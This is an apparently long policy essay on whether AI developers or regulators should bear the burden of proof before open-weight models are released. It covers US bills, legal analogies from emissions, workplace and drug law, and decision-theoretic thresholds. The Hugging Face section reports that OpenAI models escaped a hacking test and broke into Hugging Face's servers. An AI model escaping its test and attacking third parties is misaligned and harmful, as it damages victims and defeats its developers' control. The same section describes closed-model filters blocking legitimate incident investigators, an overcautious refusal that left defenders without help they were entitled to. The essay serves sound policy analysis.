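It would be absurd to make a student prove that a small translation model cannot help anyone build a weapon. Legislators usually avoid this by setting a threshold below which the requirement does not apply. Legisletter's *S. 2938* summarises a 2025 Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which covers only systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. However, computing power is only a rough guide to danger. The protein models that Maiwald and colleagues trained fall far below the bill's threshold, although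 they deal directly with viruses.

The burden of proof for the safeguard could sensibly shift between the developer and challengers. The developer would first show that the safeguard withstands an agreed list of attacks within a stated budget, and a challenger would then have to produce a successful attack within that budget. The developer would not have to rule out every possible attack. But this is fair to challengers only if they have access to the model before release, since a successful attack found afterwards comes too late.

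A developer needs to show that a better safeguard was infeasible only if it uses that claim to justify publishing a model with a weak one. A developer that withholds its model therefore has nothing to prove on this point. A regulator who sets a standard in the hope that developers will invent a way to meet it is also making a claim about feasibility, and should be able to defend it.

### Why developers might bear the burden

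Before release, usually only the developer can test the model properly, because it has the weights, the training data and the people who know how to fine-tune it. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, notes that private owners hold nearly 80 percent of the world's AI computing power and that nearly 70 percent of new AI PhDs go straight into industry. A government laboratory with a copy of the weights might still attack them less well than the developer could. If outsiders had to prove the danger, a developer would do best not to look for it. OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss might have given the company a reason to withhold the model, so under such a rule a rival that skipped the tests would have been better off.

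Defenders of open release can answer that a developer knows what its model can do but not who wants to misuse it. Intelligence agencies know the most about how many groups are trying to make a pathogen and what those groups lack, and they rarely share this with software companies. This is a good objection to making the developer prove everything about the risk, but it doesn't excuse the developer from testing its own model.

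Developers also create the risk, and most of the people who would suffer from it are strangers. Courts could in principle make a careless developer pay afterwards, but a company worth $1 billion cannot pay for $100 billion of damage, so the threat of a lawsuit reflects only a hundredth of the harm. The usual reply is that the attacker creates the risk. Like Ng's comparison with motors, this reply works for most models but not for one that could help a single user kill thousands of people.

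A mistaken refusal to release a model's weights can be reversed later, but a mistaken release is permanent. Opponents fairly point out that a refusal also does permanent harm, because a hospital that goes two years without a useful model can't recover the benefits it missed. That harm does stop growing, however, once the weights are released.

### Why those who would restrict might bear it

American law makes it hard for the government to stop a publication in advance. In 1971 the Supreme Court let two newspapers go on printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, because the government had not met its "heavy burden" of justifying a ban. It is unclear whether a file of weights counts as speech in the same way, since nobody reads weights, while people write source code partly for others to read.

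Even if weights count as speech, a court might still restrain their publication. In 1979 the government asked a federal judge, Robert Warren, to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Warren recognized that wrongly stopping the article would seriously infringe the magazine's rights. But he stopped it because wrongly allowing it might help bring about a nuclear war, after which nobody would have any rights. Six months later the government dropped the case because a newspaper had published similar information. The article's author had worked from unclassified sources, so the order may have protected very little.

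Another reason is that the people who would benefit from a release tend not to argue for it. The harm is easy to picture, while the benefits go to thousands of users who do not know one another and may not yet know that they want the model. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* describes one such benefit: any company with servers can offer an open-weight model, so competition pushes the price towards the cost of computing. The developer gets little of that saving. If proving safety costs $5 million and the developer expects to earn $1 million from the release, it will keep the model private even if the public would have gained $50 million. The obvious remedy is for the public to pay for some of the testing. The Manhattan Institute's proposal would still require proof, since American companies would publish weights on a schedule only after the models pass independent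 risk evaluations.

People who ask for restrictions may gain from them. In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopoly, says that many of the AI companies' worries about safety are sincere but that commercial considerations matter too. The article cites a Mozilla estimate that closed American models led their open-weight competitors by just over four months in September 2026. A company with so short a lead would profit from a rule that kept its competitors' weights private, which is a reason to distrust its testimony. There is just as much reason to distrust a developer who testifies that its own open model is harmless. A tester with no stake in the result provides better evidence in both cases.

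### When the risk is worth taking

Suppose that releasing a model brings a benefit B that withholding it would not, and that with probability p the release leads to a loss L that withholding would have prevented. Like marginal risk, p leaves out attacks that would have happened anyway. The expected value of the release is

B − pL

which is positive only if

p < B / L

If the disaster would also wipe out the benefit, the expected value is (1 − p)B − pL and the threshold becomes B / (B + L). The two thresholds are nearly equal when L is much larger than B.

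Suppose that, in the invented case, publishing the developer's model is worth a total of $50 million to everyone, while an attack with a pathogen would do $100 billion of damage. Then B / L is 0.0005, and the release is worth it only if the chance of causing an attack is below 1 in 2,000. The developer's expert puts that chance at 1 in 10,000 and the regulator's expert puts it at 1 in 500, and neither can show that the other is wrong.

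| Who has the burden | What they must show | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | The chance is below 1 in 2,000 | They cannot show it, so the weights stay private |
| The regulator | The chance is above 1 in 2,000 | They cannot show it, so the developer publishes |

Both rows have the same model, evidence and experts. If both experts had given figures below 1 in 2,000, or both above it, the burden of proof would have made no difference.

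The stakes also suggest where to put it. If the developer's expert is right, the expected harm is $10 million, so withholding the model wastes $40 million. If the regulator's expert is right, the expected harm is $200 million, so publishing costs a net $150 million. Let q be the chance that the regulator's expert is right. Withholding is the better choice when

150q > 40(1 − q)

that is, when q is above about 21%. The developer should therefore have to persuade people that its expert is right with at least 79% confidence, which is well above an even chance and well short of certainty. With a loss of $20 billion instead of $100 billion, the threshold would rise to 1 in 400, and the release would be worth it on either expert's figure. A benefit of $250 million would have the same effect, so it matters a good deal who estimates B and whether they count the people who never turn up to argue.

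Neither side could establish p directly. If n independent releases of a certain kind have led to no attacks, the chance of an attack per release is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Showing that it is below 1 in 2,000 would therefore take 6,000 releases of comparable models without an attack. A regulator would find it just as hard to show that the chance is above 1 in 2,000 without waiting for an attack. Taken literally, then, a burden of proving p means that whoever carries it always loses. A workable rule has to be based on things people can test, such as how much the altered model helps a novice in a laboratory exercise and how much it costs to remove the safeguard. Someone would then have to judge what probability those results imply.

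### Waiting for better evidence

The B / L rule compares publishing now with never publishing, but a developer can also wait. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied decisions such as whether to build a dam on wild land. They showed that when one choice is permanent and more information is coming, being able to wait for that information has a value that an ordinary cost-benefit comparison leaves out.

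Suppose there is a 10% chance that the regulator's expert is right, that a year of testing would show which expert is right, and that a year's delay would reduce the benefit from $50 million to $40 million.

| Option | Developer's expert is right (90%) | Regulator's expert is right (10%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish now | +$40 million | −$150 million | +$21 million |
| Wait a year, then decide | +$30 million | 0 | +$27 million |
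| Never publish | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Publishing now passes the B / L test because it is better than never publishing, but waiting is better still. With these figures, waiting is the best choice whenever the regulator's expert has more than about a 6% chance of being right. At 6%, the average of the two experts' estimates, weighted by how likely each expert is to be right, is about 1 in 4,600. Because publishing is irreversible, a developer that publishes today may accept less than half the probability of disaster that it otherwise could.

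A developer that offers the model from its own servers can start earning the benefit at once and withdraw the model if the tests go badly, so it doesn't need such a low threshold. The argument also depends on the experts learning something from the tests. If a year of testing wouldn't change their views, the delay costs $10 million and achieves nothing. This is a reason to put the burden of production on the developer, who can make sure the year isn't wasted, and to set a date on which the regulator must reconsider any refusal.

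### Car makers and the 1975 standards

American courts have dealt with claims of infeasibility for decades. The 1970 amendments to the Clean Air Act required cars of the 1975 model year to emit 90% less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons than 1970 cars. The only exemption Congress allowed manufacturers was a one-year suspension. To get it, a company had to show that it had tried in good faith and that the technology was not available. The suspension also had to be essential to the public interest or to public health and welfare, and the National Academy of Sciences must not have found that the technology existed. EPA Administrator William Ruckelshaus denied the manufacturers a suspension.

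In *International Harvester v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), a federal appeals court in Washington sent the decision back to Ruckelshaus. Judge Harold Leventhal agreed that the companies first had to show that the technology was unavailable. They had done so with results from their test cars, and the Academy had come to a similar view. Ruckelshaus had responded by adjusting test-car results for factors such as the amount of lead in future petrol, and predicting that the 1975 cars would pass. Leventhal held that the agency then had to show that its method was reliable, and that it had not done so. He also thought that a needless suspension would do modest harm to the air, while a mistaken refusal might disrupt a major industry. Ruckelshaus granted the suspension two months later, with interim limits strict enough that many 1975 cars came with catalytic converters.

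A developer in this position would have to present its evidence first, including the attacks it ran on the best known safeguards. If the regulator replied that larger models will be harder to attack, citing Glarou and Jaggi's results with DETER, it would have to defend a forecast for models far larger than any in that experiment. On present evidence, it would probably fail. But the developer would win only a short suspension with an interim standard, and only if it had made a real effort. Leventhal's weighing of mistakes could also go against the developer, because a year of somewhat dirtier cars does much less harm than a pathogen attack.

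### Employers who cannot comply

When the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) limits a toxic substance in the workplace, it has to show that industry can meet the limit. In *United Steelworkers v. Marshall* (1980), a case about lead in factory air, the same court in Washington held that OSHA must show a reasonable possibility that the typical firm could comply in most of its operations. After that, a firm that says it can't comply has to prove it.

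A firm that breaks a safety standard can defend itself by showing that the required measure was technologically or economically infeasible, or would have made the necessary work impossible. It must also show that it protected its workers in another way or that no feasible alternative existed. The burden of proof about alternatives was disputed. In 1986 the commission that hears these cases put it on the government, in a case about Dun-Par, a contractor whose employees had worked at the open edges of floors without guardrails. A federal appeals court reversed the commission in 1988, and in 1991 the commission accepted that the employer has to address alternatives.

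An employer that cannot put up guardrails should have to explain whether harnesses or nets would work, because it knows the site and an inspector would have to guess. By the same reasoning, a developer that pleads infeasibility should have to explain whether data filtering, staged access or offering the model from its own servers would work. Showing that nobody can build a durable safeguard would be only part of the defence. The comparison is generous to the developer in one respect, because the workplace defence assumes that the work has to be done, whereas people disagree about whether a particular set of weights needs to be public.

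### Drug companies

Hatheway compares AI testing with drug trials, which companies must run under rules set by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The history of those rules shows how much a default can matter. Under a 1938 law, a company could sell a new drug unless the FDA objected within a fixed period, initially 60 days. In September 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer, had no proof that it was dangerous, but she repeatedly found the application incomplete, which restarted the period each time. She was still asking for data when doctors in Germany and Australia linked the drug to severe birth defects. About 10,000 affected children were born worldwide, very few of them in the United States. In 1962 Congress changed the default by requiring companies to wait for the FDA's approval and to supply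 substantial evidence that a drug works.

The FDA refuses a drug whose dangers outweigh its benefits, even if the company tried hard to make a safer version and couldn't. The law does allow dangerous drugs when their benefits are large enough, including very toxic ones that doctors use against cancer. In 1998 the FDA approved thalidomide for a painful complication of leprosy, with tight controls on who could prescribe, dispense and take it. A developer can't enforce controls like those on weights it has published, so the nearest equivalent for a dangerous model is access through the developer's servers.

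The FDA does allow for a different plea, that the *proof* is infeasible. Researchers may not expose volunteers to anthrax to test a treatment, so since 2002 the agency has accepted animal studies as evidence that such drugs work. Companies must still show that the drugs are safe in people. AI developers face a similar obstacle because they cannot recruit terrorists to test their safeguards. Laboratory exercises and simulated attackers would be reasonable substitutes. A developer that argued that proof was too difficult would then get an easier test, but would still have to pass it.

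| Area of law | What someone pleading infeasibility must show | What they get if they succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Car emissions | The technology is unavailable and they tried in good faith; the regulator must then defend any forecast to the contrary | One more year, under an interim limit |
| Workplace safety | They could not comply, and they used an alternative or had none | No penalty for that breach |
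| Drug approval | The plea is no defence for a drug whose dangers outweigh its benefits | If only the proof is infeasible, a different kind of test |

### The American bills of 2026

In the autumn of 2026, members of Congress proposed several ways to divide the burden of proof, none of which is yet law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of these proposals. Each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

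Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. It would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, much as drug makers must for a new drug, and independent organisations would do the testing. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would instead place government evaluators inside the companies. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), a press release from Jacobs' office, Maloy said companies should be able to "show they've done their homework" before their systems go into wide use. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, like the MONITOR Act, relies on independent testers, but it sets no binding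 federal safety standards. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes a framework under which high-risk systems would have to be shown to be safe in isolated government facilities.

Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published in October, would put the burden of proof on the government. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to block a model. It would have to show a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion of damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

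*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports that the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the independent evaluators. The court would have to consider the harm that a blocking order would do to the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objected that the bill did not require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model alone. In the decision rule's terms, the court would have to count B but could overlook L. In comments collected in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, Calvin also complained that the department would have to show why no alternative would prevent the catastrophe. Workplace law reverses the burden of proof on alternatives.

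The draft has some merit. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, thought it weaker than the FRONTIER Act, but pointed out that emergency powers are among the easiest for a president to abuse against a company he dislikes. That worry was plausible, since CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the Trump administration banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February 2026, and that in June Washington forced the company to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks.

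Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, defended the court's role by comparing it to how courts handle urgent workplace and chemical dangers, though he accepted that the bar must not be so high that nobody uses the power. Mowshowitz replied in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that mistakes with frontier AI may be irreversible, and that even in workplace law the government can get a temporary order without first notifying the employer. He wants the government to take a model down first and argue later. By the end of November, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei was proposing mandatory risk assessments and independent testing, with government authority to block models that fail, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

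Nobody can recall open weights, so Mowshowitz's order of events cannot work for them, and the argument has to come before release. The 2025 bill addresses this explicitly. Its definition of "deploy", reproduced in ETO AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), includes releasing an open-source system, and the bill would bar developers from deploying unless they had complied with the government's evaluation programme. Publishing weights is also a release in the ordinary sense, so the MONITOR Act's requirement of approval before release would naturally cover it, as would the SAFE draft's tests before external deployment.

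Anthropic's draft fits open weights badly, mainly because of the word "imminent". The model in the invented case would help someone make a pathogen, a danger the draft covers. But an attacker might need a year to remove the safeguard, collect materials and learn the laboratory work. The danger could therefore be serious on the day of release without being imminent, and by the time it was imminent, an order against the developer would no longer affect the released copies. The original FRONTIER Act of July 2026, published by Rep. Trahan's office, used the same figures of 50 people and $1 billion but defined catastrophic risk as "foreseeable and material", and the pathogen model would meet that definition on the day of release.

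The SAFE draft temporarily has a milder version of the same problem. Hashim and colleagues report that the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other measures would not take effect for 18 months. Until then, a developer could publish weights without first showing that they met any federal standard, and the government would have to rely on the emergency orders, which Jacobs describes as being for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger".

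## Whether holding a model back is a real alternative

A developer can keep a model's weights private by not releasing them, so a duty to withhold them is consistent with "ought implies can". But a surgeon with dirty instruments can also decline to operate, and that would be wrong if the patient had a burst appendix. The no-release view depends on the assumption that withholding a dangerous model does much less harm than leaving that patient to die.

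### Two duties that clash

Suppose the developer also has a duty to publish. With R for release and S for a durable safeguard, as before, four claims are then in play:

1. O(R): the developer ought to release the weights.
2. O(¬R ∨ S): it ought not to release them without a durable safeguard.
3. ¬◇S: nobody can build a durable safeguard.
4. O(p) → ◇p: "ought implies can".

If two duties hold at once, they normally add up to a duty to do both things. Lines 1 and 2 therefore give

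O(R ∧ (¬R ∨ S))

The only way to satisfy both parts is to release the weights with a durable safeguard, so this is the same as O(R ∧ S). Line 4 then implies that releasing with a durable safeguard is possible, which contradicts line 3.

One way out is to deny that a duty to do each of two things implies a duty to do both. The philosopher Bernard Williams did so in 1965, to allow for people who face two duties and cannot fulfil both. His position is consistent, but it doesn't help a developer that must soon decide whether to publish a model's weights. In practice, the developer has to give up either line 1 or line 2. If it gives up line 1, it withholds the weights. If it gives up line 2, it publishes them with the best safeguard it has, and still has a duty to warn health agencies.

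The clash arises only if the developer has a duty to publish *these weights*. If it has only a good reason to publish, a better reason not to can outweigh that reason without any clash. A duty to let hospitals use a good model doesn't clash with line 2 either, if the developer can serve the hospitals from its own computers.

### The letter of July 2026

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, a model close to the best American ones, and said it would publish the weights within days. Reports followed that US officials might ban American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), Kimi K3 set off an industry campaign to defend open weights. On 24 July Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, shared an open letter urging Washington to avoid "premature restrictions"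 on open models. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) reproduces the letter and reports more than 270 signatories by 3 August.

The signatories argue that open weights let start-ups, universities and public bodies build on models they could not afford to train, and that competition among the firms that adapt and run these models lowers prices. They add that customers keep control of their data and avoid depending on one supplier. They also argue that defenders get tools comparable to those attackers use, and that outside researchers can find and help fix a model's flaws.

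Cybernews' *Open-weight AI models test cybersecurity defenses* reports that the bank Revolut cut its coding costs by 90% after moving 2,000 engineers from Anthropic's and OpenAI's products to Chinese open-weight models. But those models were already public, and Revolut's engineers don't need a model that can help with pathogens. The benefit of publishing another model, like its marginal risk, is only what it adds to the open models people already have. A developer might also provide most of that benefit by publishing a version trained without the dangerous material.

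Privacy and independence are harder to provide without publishing a model's weights. Users who run a model themselves send no data to its developer, and the developer can't change or withdraw the model they rely on. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its most advanced models. The Independent's *Cyber security experts warn White House of ‘dangerous’ Anthropic ban* (2026) describes a protest letter from security researchers, whose signatories included leaders from Adobe, Nvidia and Zoom. If the models had been open-weight, the government could not have cut off copies that people abroad had already downloaded. This is a strong argument for having some good open-weight models, but a much weaker argument that any particular developer must publish its most dangerous one.

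The letter's signatories don't claim that developers must release their models. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) points out that Google and OpenAI, which both signed, still depend on selling access to closed models. If developers had a duty to publish their best models, both companies were breaking it when they signed. The signatories argue against prohibition, so their letter supports at most a right to release. They also concede that a developer cannot control weights after release and that altered versions are difficult to trace or reverse.

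Both sides had money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, while Amazon and Microsoft, which also signed, rent out computers to run them. Anthropic loses customers when firms like Revolut switch to open models. In Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), published two days before the letter, critics including David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, warned that scrutiny of open models could entrench the largest companies. OpenAI then signed the letter within days. These interests are a reason to check each side's factual claims, especially the claim that openness helps defenders.

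### Whether openness helps defenders

If publishing a model prevented more attacks than it enabled, withholding it would be more dangerous than publishing it, and the reason for the conditional duty would be a reason to publish.

Anthropic was the only leading American developer that declined to sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why in a company statement on 27 July. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about misuse, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the attackers. He wanted mandatory safety tests before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He also wanted tighter controls on chip sales to China and action against large-scale distillation, which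 means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

Amodei rejected the claim that broad access necessarily favours defenders, and thought it was at least as likely to favour attackers. For example, he argued that a capable enough model might let someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while defending against the virus would take years even in the best case.

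The two sides have partly different dangers in mind. A company that finds a flaw in its software can often send a fix to millions of machines within days, so a tool that finds flaws helps defenders as well as attackers. But learning that a virus could be made deadlier protects nobody until someone has developed, tested, manufactured and delivered a vaccine. With Covid-19, almost eleven months passed between the publication of the virus's genome and Britain's first authorisation of a vaccine, and that was exceptionally fast. The signatories rely heavily on the record of open-source software, which is reasonable evidence about hacking but poor evidence about pathogens. In the invented case, the developer would have to show that vaccine makers need the weights and that access to the model on its servers would not be enough.

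Amodei thinks that testing before release should settle such questions. Tests can measure what a model can do, but the balance between attack and defence also depends on how quickly hospitals patch their software and how many vaccine factories there are. A lab testing models would have to get those facts elsewhere.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

The best real example for the signatories comes from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how an autonomous AI agent broke into the company's systems in July and left a log of more than 17,000 events. Staff first tried to analyse the log with leading closed models, but the providers' filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator pasting in attack commands from an attacker. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies the closed models as Anthropic's Claude Opus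 and Fable. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on their own computers. They finished in hours what would usually take days, without sending the stolen passwords and keys in the log outside the company.

According to The Indian Express, OpenAI disclosed that some of its most advanced models, which are closed, had escaped from a test of their hacking abilities and broken into Hugging Face's servers. Restricting open weights would not have prevented this attack, and the signatories' warning that closed models can also fail was fair.

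However, the case does little to support a duty to publish stronger models. Hugging Face needed a capable model that it could run itself, and it already had one. It advised other defenders to have such a model ready before an incident, and added that its experience was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models. To justify a more dangerous release on these grounds, a developer would have to show that GLM-5.2 and its successors were no longer good enough for the job.

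GLM-5.2 was useful to the investigators partly because it doesn't refuse requests, but it doesn't refuse attackers' requests either. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that SaferAI, a non-profit, gave the model a series of tasks in offensive hacking and in biology with both peaceful and harmful uses, and the model refused none of them.

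### "Someone else will release it anyway"

A developer might accept all this and still say that withholding a model is pointless, because a rival will soon publish one just as dangerous. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), measures how soon by comparing open models with earlier closed ones on 70 short hacking tasks and on simulated company networks.

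| Open-weight model | Test | Closed models with similar results | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Simulated networks | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

Through most of 2025 the lag had been six to ten months. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it comes from only a few networks. It also warns that the figures don't measure other abilities or predict how quickly open models will match the large jump in hacking ability that two closed models made in April 2026. The only evidence for biology is rougher. SaferAI put GLM-5.2 a few months behind leading closed models in that area also.

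Suppose, then, that a rival will publish an equally capable model in T months whatever this developer does. Let b be the monthly benefit of having such a model in public hands, and h the expected monthly harm. Publishing now makes a difference only until the rival's model arrives, so compared with never publishing it is worth

(b − h) × T

If b is $2 million a month and h is $5 million a month (a 1 in 20,000 monthly chance of an attack that does $100 billion of damage), publishing six months before the rival does a net $18 million of expected harm. Publishing two months before does $6 million. A shorter lead reduces the net harm but never turns it into a benefit, because the public also gains less from getting the model early. The rival's plans therefore give the developer no new reason to publish.

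The formula treats the two models as interchangeable, but they may not be. The Manhattan Institute cites independent tests in which Chinese open models were far easier to hijack than American ones, so ordinary users might be better off with an American model. But attackers would choose whichever model was easier to misuse, so releasing the safer one would do little to reduce misuse. The formula also treats h as constant. It is probably highest at the start, before defenders have prepared, which is why AISI describes the lag as preparation time. This would make an early release worse than the formula suggests.

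T is also a forecast, and it changed a good deal during the autumn of 2026. *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, by Ding and Anderson, reports that Alibaba unveiled its latest flagship model without the weights, and that Tencent and Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of theirs. In October the Chinese government proposed requiring a licence to export the weights of the country's most advanced models. According to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*, the draft covers models with at least 2 trillion parameters and those that rank in the world's top ten. American restrictions on computing may slow Chinese developers further. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) cites a person familiar with Moonshot's operations, who said the gap between the company's major releases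 could grow from about six months to more than a year if it lost all its overseas computing.

Other evidence suggests that the releases will continue. The Chinese draft promises streamlined procedures, such as automatic licences, for open-source AI, and ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax have already registered to keep releasing models openly. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) notes that the draft exempts technology that is already public, which gives companies an incentive to publish large models before the draft becomes final. In late November, the law firm Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) still described the draft's scope as unsettled. A developer that says someone else will release a model should be able to say who will do so and roughly when.

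### One developer and all developers

"We can't stop this" is true if "this" means dangerous weights ever becoming public, since no developer can prevent that on its own. By "ought implies can", no developer has a duty to prevent it. But if "this" means the release of a developer's own weights, the claim is false, because each developer can keep its own weights private, and that is all the conditional duty requires.

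All the developers together could keep dangerous weights out of circulation, because each can withhold its own, but they have no agreement to do so. Companies in rival countries may find one very hard to reach. If an agreement is impossible, the developers as a group have no duty to keep the weights out of circulation, but that leaves open whether each developer must still withhold its own.

Other people's refusal to cooperate sometimes removes a person's duty to act. If it takes four people to push a car out of a ditch and three refuse, the fourth has no duty to push alone, because it would achieve nothing. But if looters are emptying a shop, a passer-by still may not take a television, even though the looters will take everything anyway, because the passer-by would be taking part in the harm. A developer that publishes a dangerous model is more like the passer-by. It would be supplying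 the means for an attack, and it can avoid doing so without anyone else's help.

Someone who judges acts only by their results will reply that the shopkeeper loses the television either way. This is a fair objection if one more release changes nothing, but a release can change quite a lot. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by UK AISI and the US government's AI testing centre, CAISI, compared Kimi K3 with GLM-5.2, until then the open model most capable at hacking. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average and Kimi K3 reached step 17. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. Moonshot's release therefore made open models better at hacking, though the best closed models were still well ahead, at 28.5 steps on average.

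If Moonshot had kept Kimi K3's weights private, attackers who wanted an open model would have had to use GLM-5.2 for longer. Z.ai published GLM-5.3 in August, so if that model was as good at hacking as Kimi K3, withholding Kimi K3 would have gained defenders only a few weeks.

One developer's choice may also influence what others regard as normal. A week after Anthropic restricted access to Mythos in April 2026, OpenAI announced that it would offer its own hacking model only to verified defenders. By November Chinese developers were holding back weights or hacking abilities too. But Ding and Anderson link the Chinese changes to signals from the Chinese government, so its proposals may explain them better than Anthropic's example does.

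Beijing's proposals make an agreement seem more plausible. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) describes an emerging policy under which developers could freely release basic models, would need a security review for the most advanced, and would have to keep the most sensitive inside China. Amodei says that mandatory testing would have to be global to work, and thinks China might cooperate against biological weapons out of self-interest. A developer that cannot bring about such an agreement can still support one, and can tell others what it is withholding and why.

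### Between publishing and withholding

A developer that keeps its weights private can still sell access to the model over the internet. This brings in money directly, whereas anyone may run a published model without paying its developer. A small developer without enough computers can have a cloud company run the model for it. Withholding weights is therefore far from ruinous for most developers. Users lose more than developers do, and how much they lose depends on how access is arranged.

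| Arrangement | What users get | What they give up |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted access for everyone | The model's ordinary abilities, with no need for expensive chips | Privacy from the developer, a guarantee that access will last, and any honest work that the filters block |
| Hosted access for vetted users | The sensitive abilities too, with fewer refusals | The same privacy and permanence; people who fail the vetting get nothing extra |
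| Weights under contract for a few organisations | Privacy and local control | Access for everyone else; a single leak has the same effect as publishing |
| Publication after a delay | Eventually, all the benefits of open weights | The benefits in the meantime |

Vetted access to AI models already exists for cybersecurity. OpenAI's programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, checks users' identities and gives those in the highest tier a version of GPT-5.4 with fewer restrictions. Security Boulevard's *OpenAI Follows Anthropic in Limiting Access to Its Cyber-Focused Model* (2026) reports that OpenAI was expanding the programme in April to thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of security teams. Anthropic at first admitted just 11 organisations to Mythos, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI opens its cybersecurity model to thousands of defenders*. Admitting more defenders gives impostors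 more chances to get in, but a small programme leaves out people with a good claim to access. IDM's *Glasswing ANZ Shut Out, But OpenAI Opens a Door* describes how Anthropic's programme excluded organisations in Australia and New Zealand.

A vetted account with fewer refusals would probably have let Hugging Face analyse its log with a closed model. But vetting doesn't solve the privacy problem, because Hugging Face would still have had to send the stolen passwords and keys to another company during an emergency.

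Delay suits models that become less dangerous with time, for instance because defenders have fixed the flaws the model could find. The Manhattan Institute proposes scheduled releases, and in return American developers would get antitrust protection when they cooperate on security. Delay does much less for a model that helps with pathogens. Staged access has the same limit, because its last stage still makes the weights available to everyone.

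In the invented case, the developer could offer its model to everyone from its own servers with a filter for dangerous biology, and switch the filter off for vetted vaccine researchers. This would exclude a hospital that is not allowed to send patient records to another company. The hospital could run an older or weaker open-weight model instead, so it would lose only the new model's advantage over that one, which is likely to be small for summarising patient notes. The loss would be larger for a laboratory that needed the new model's knowledge of biology and could not share its data, and that laboratory is the best candidate for receiving the weights under contract.
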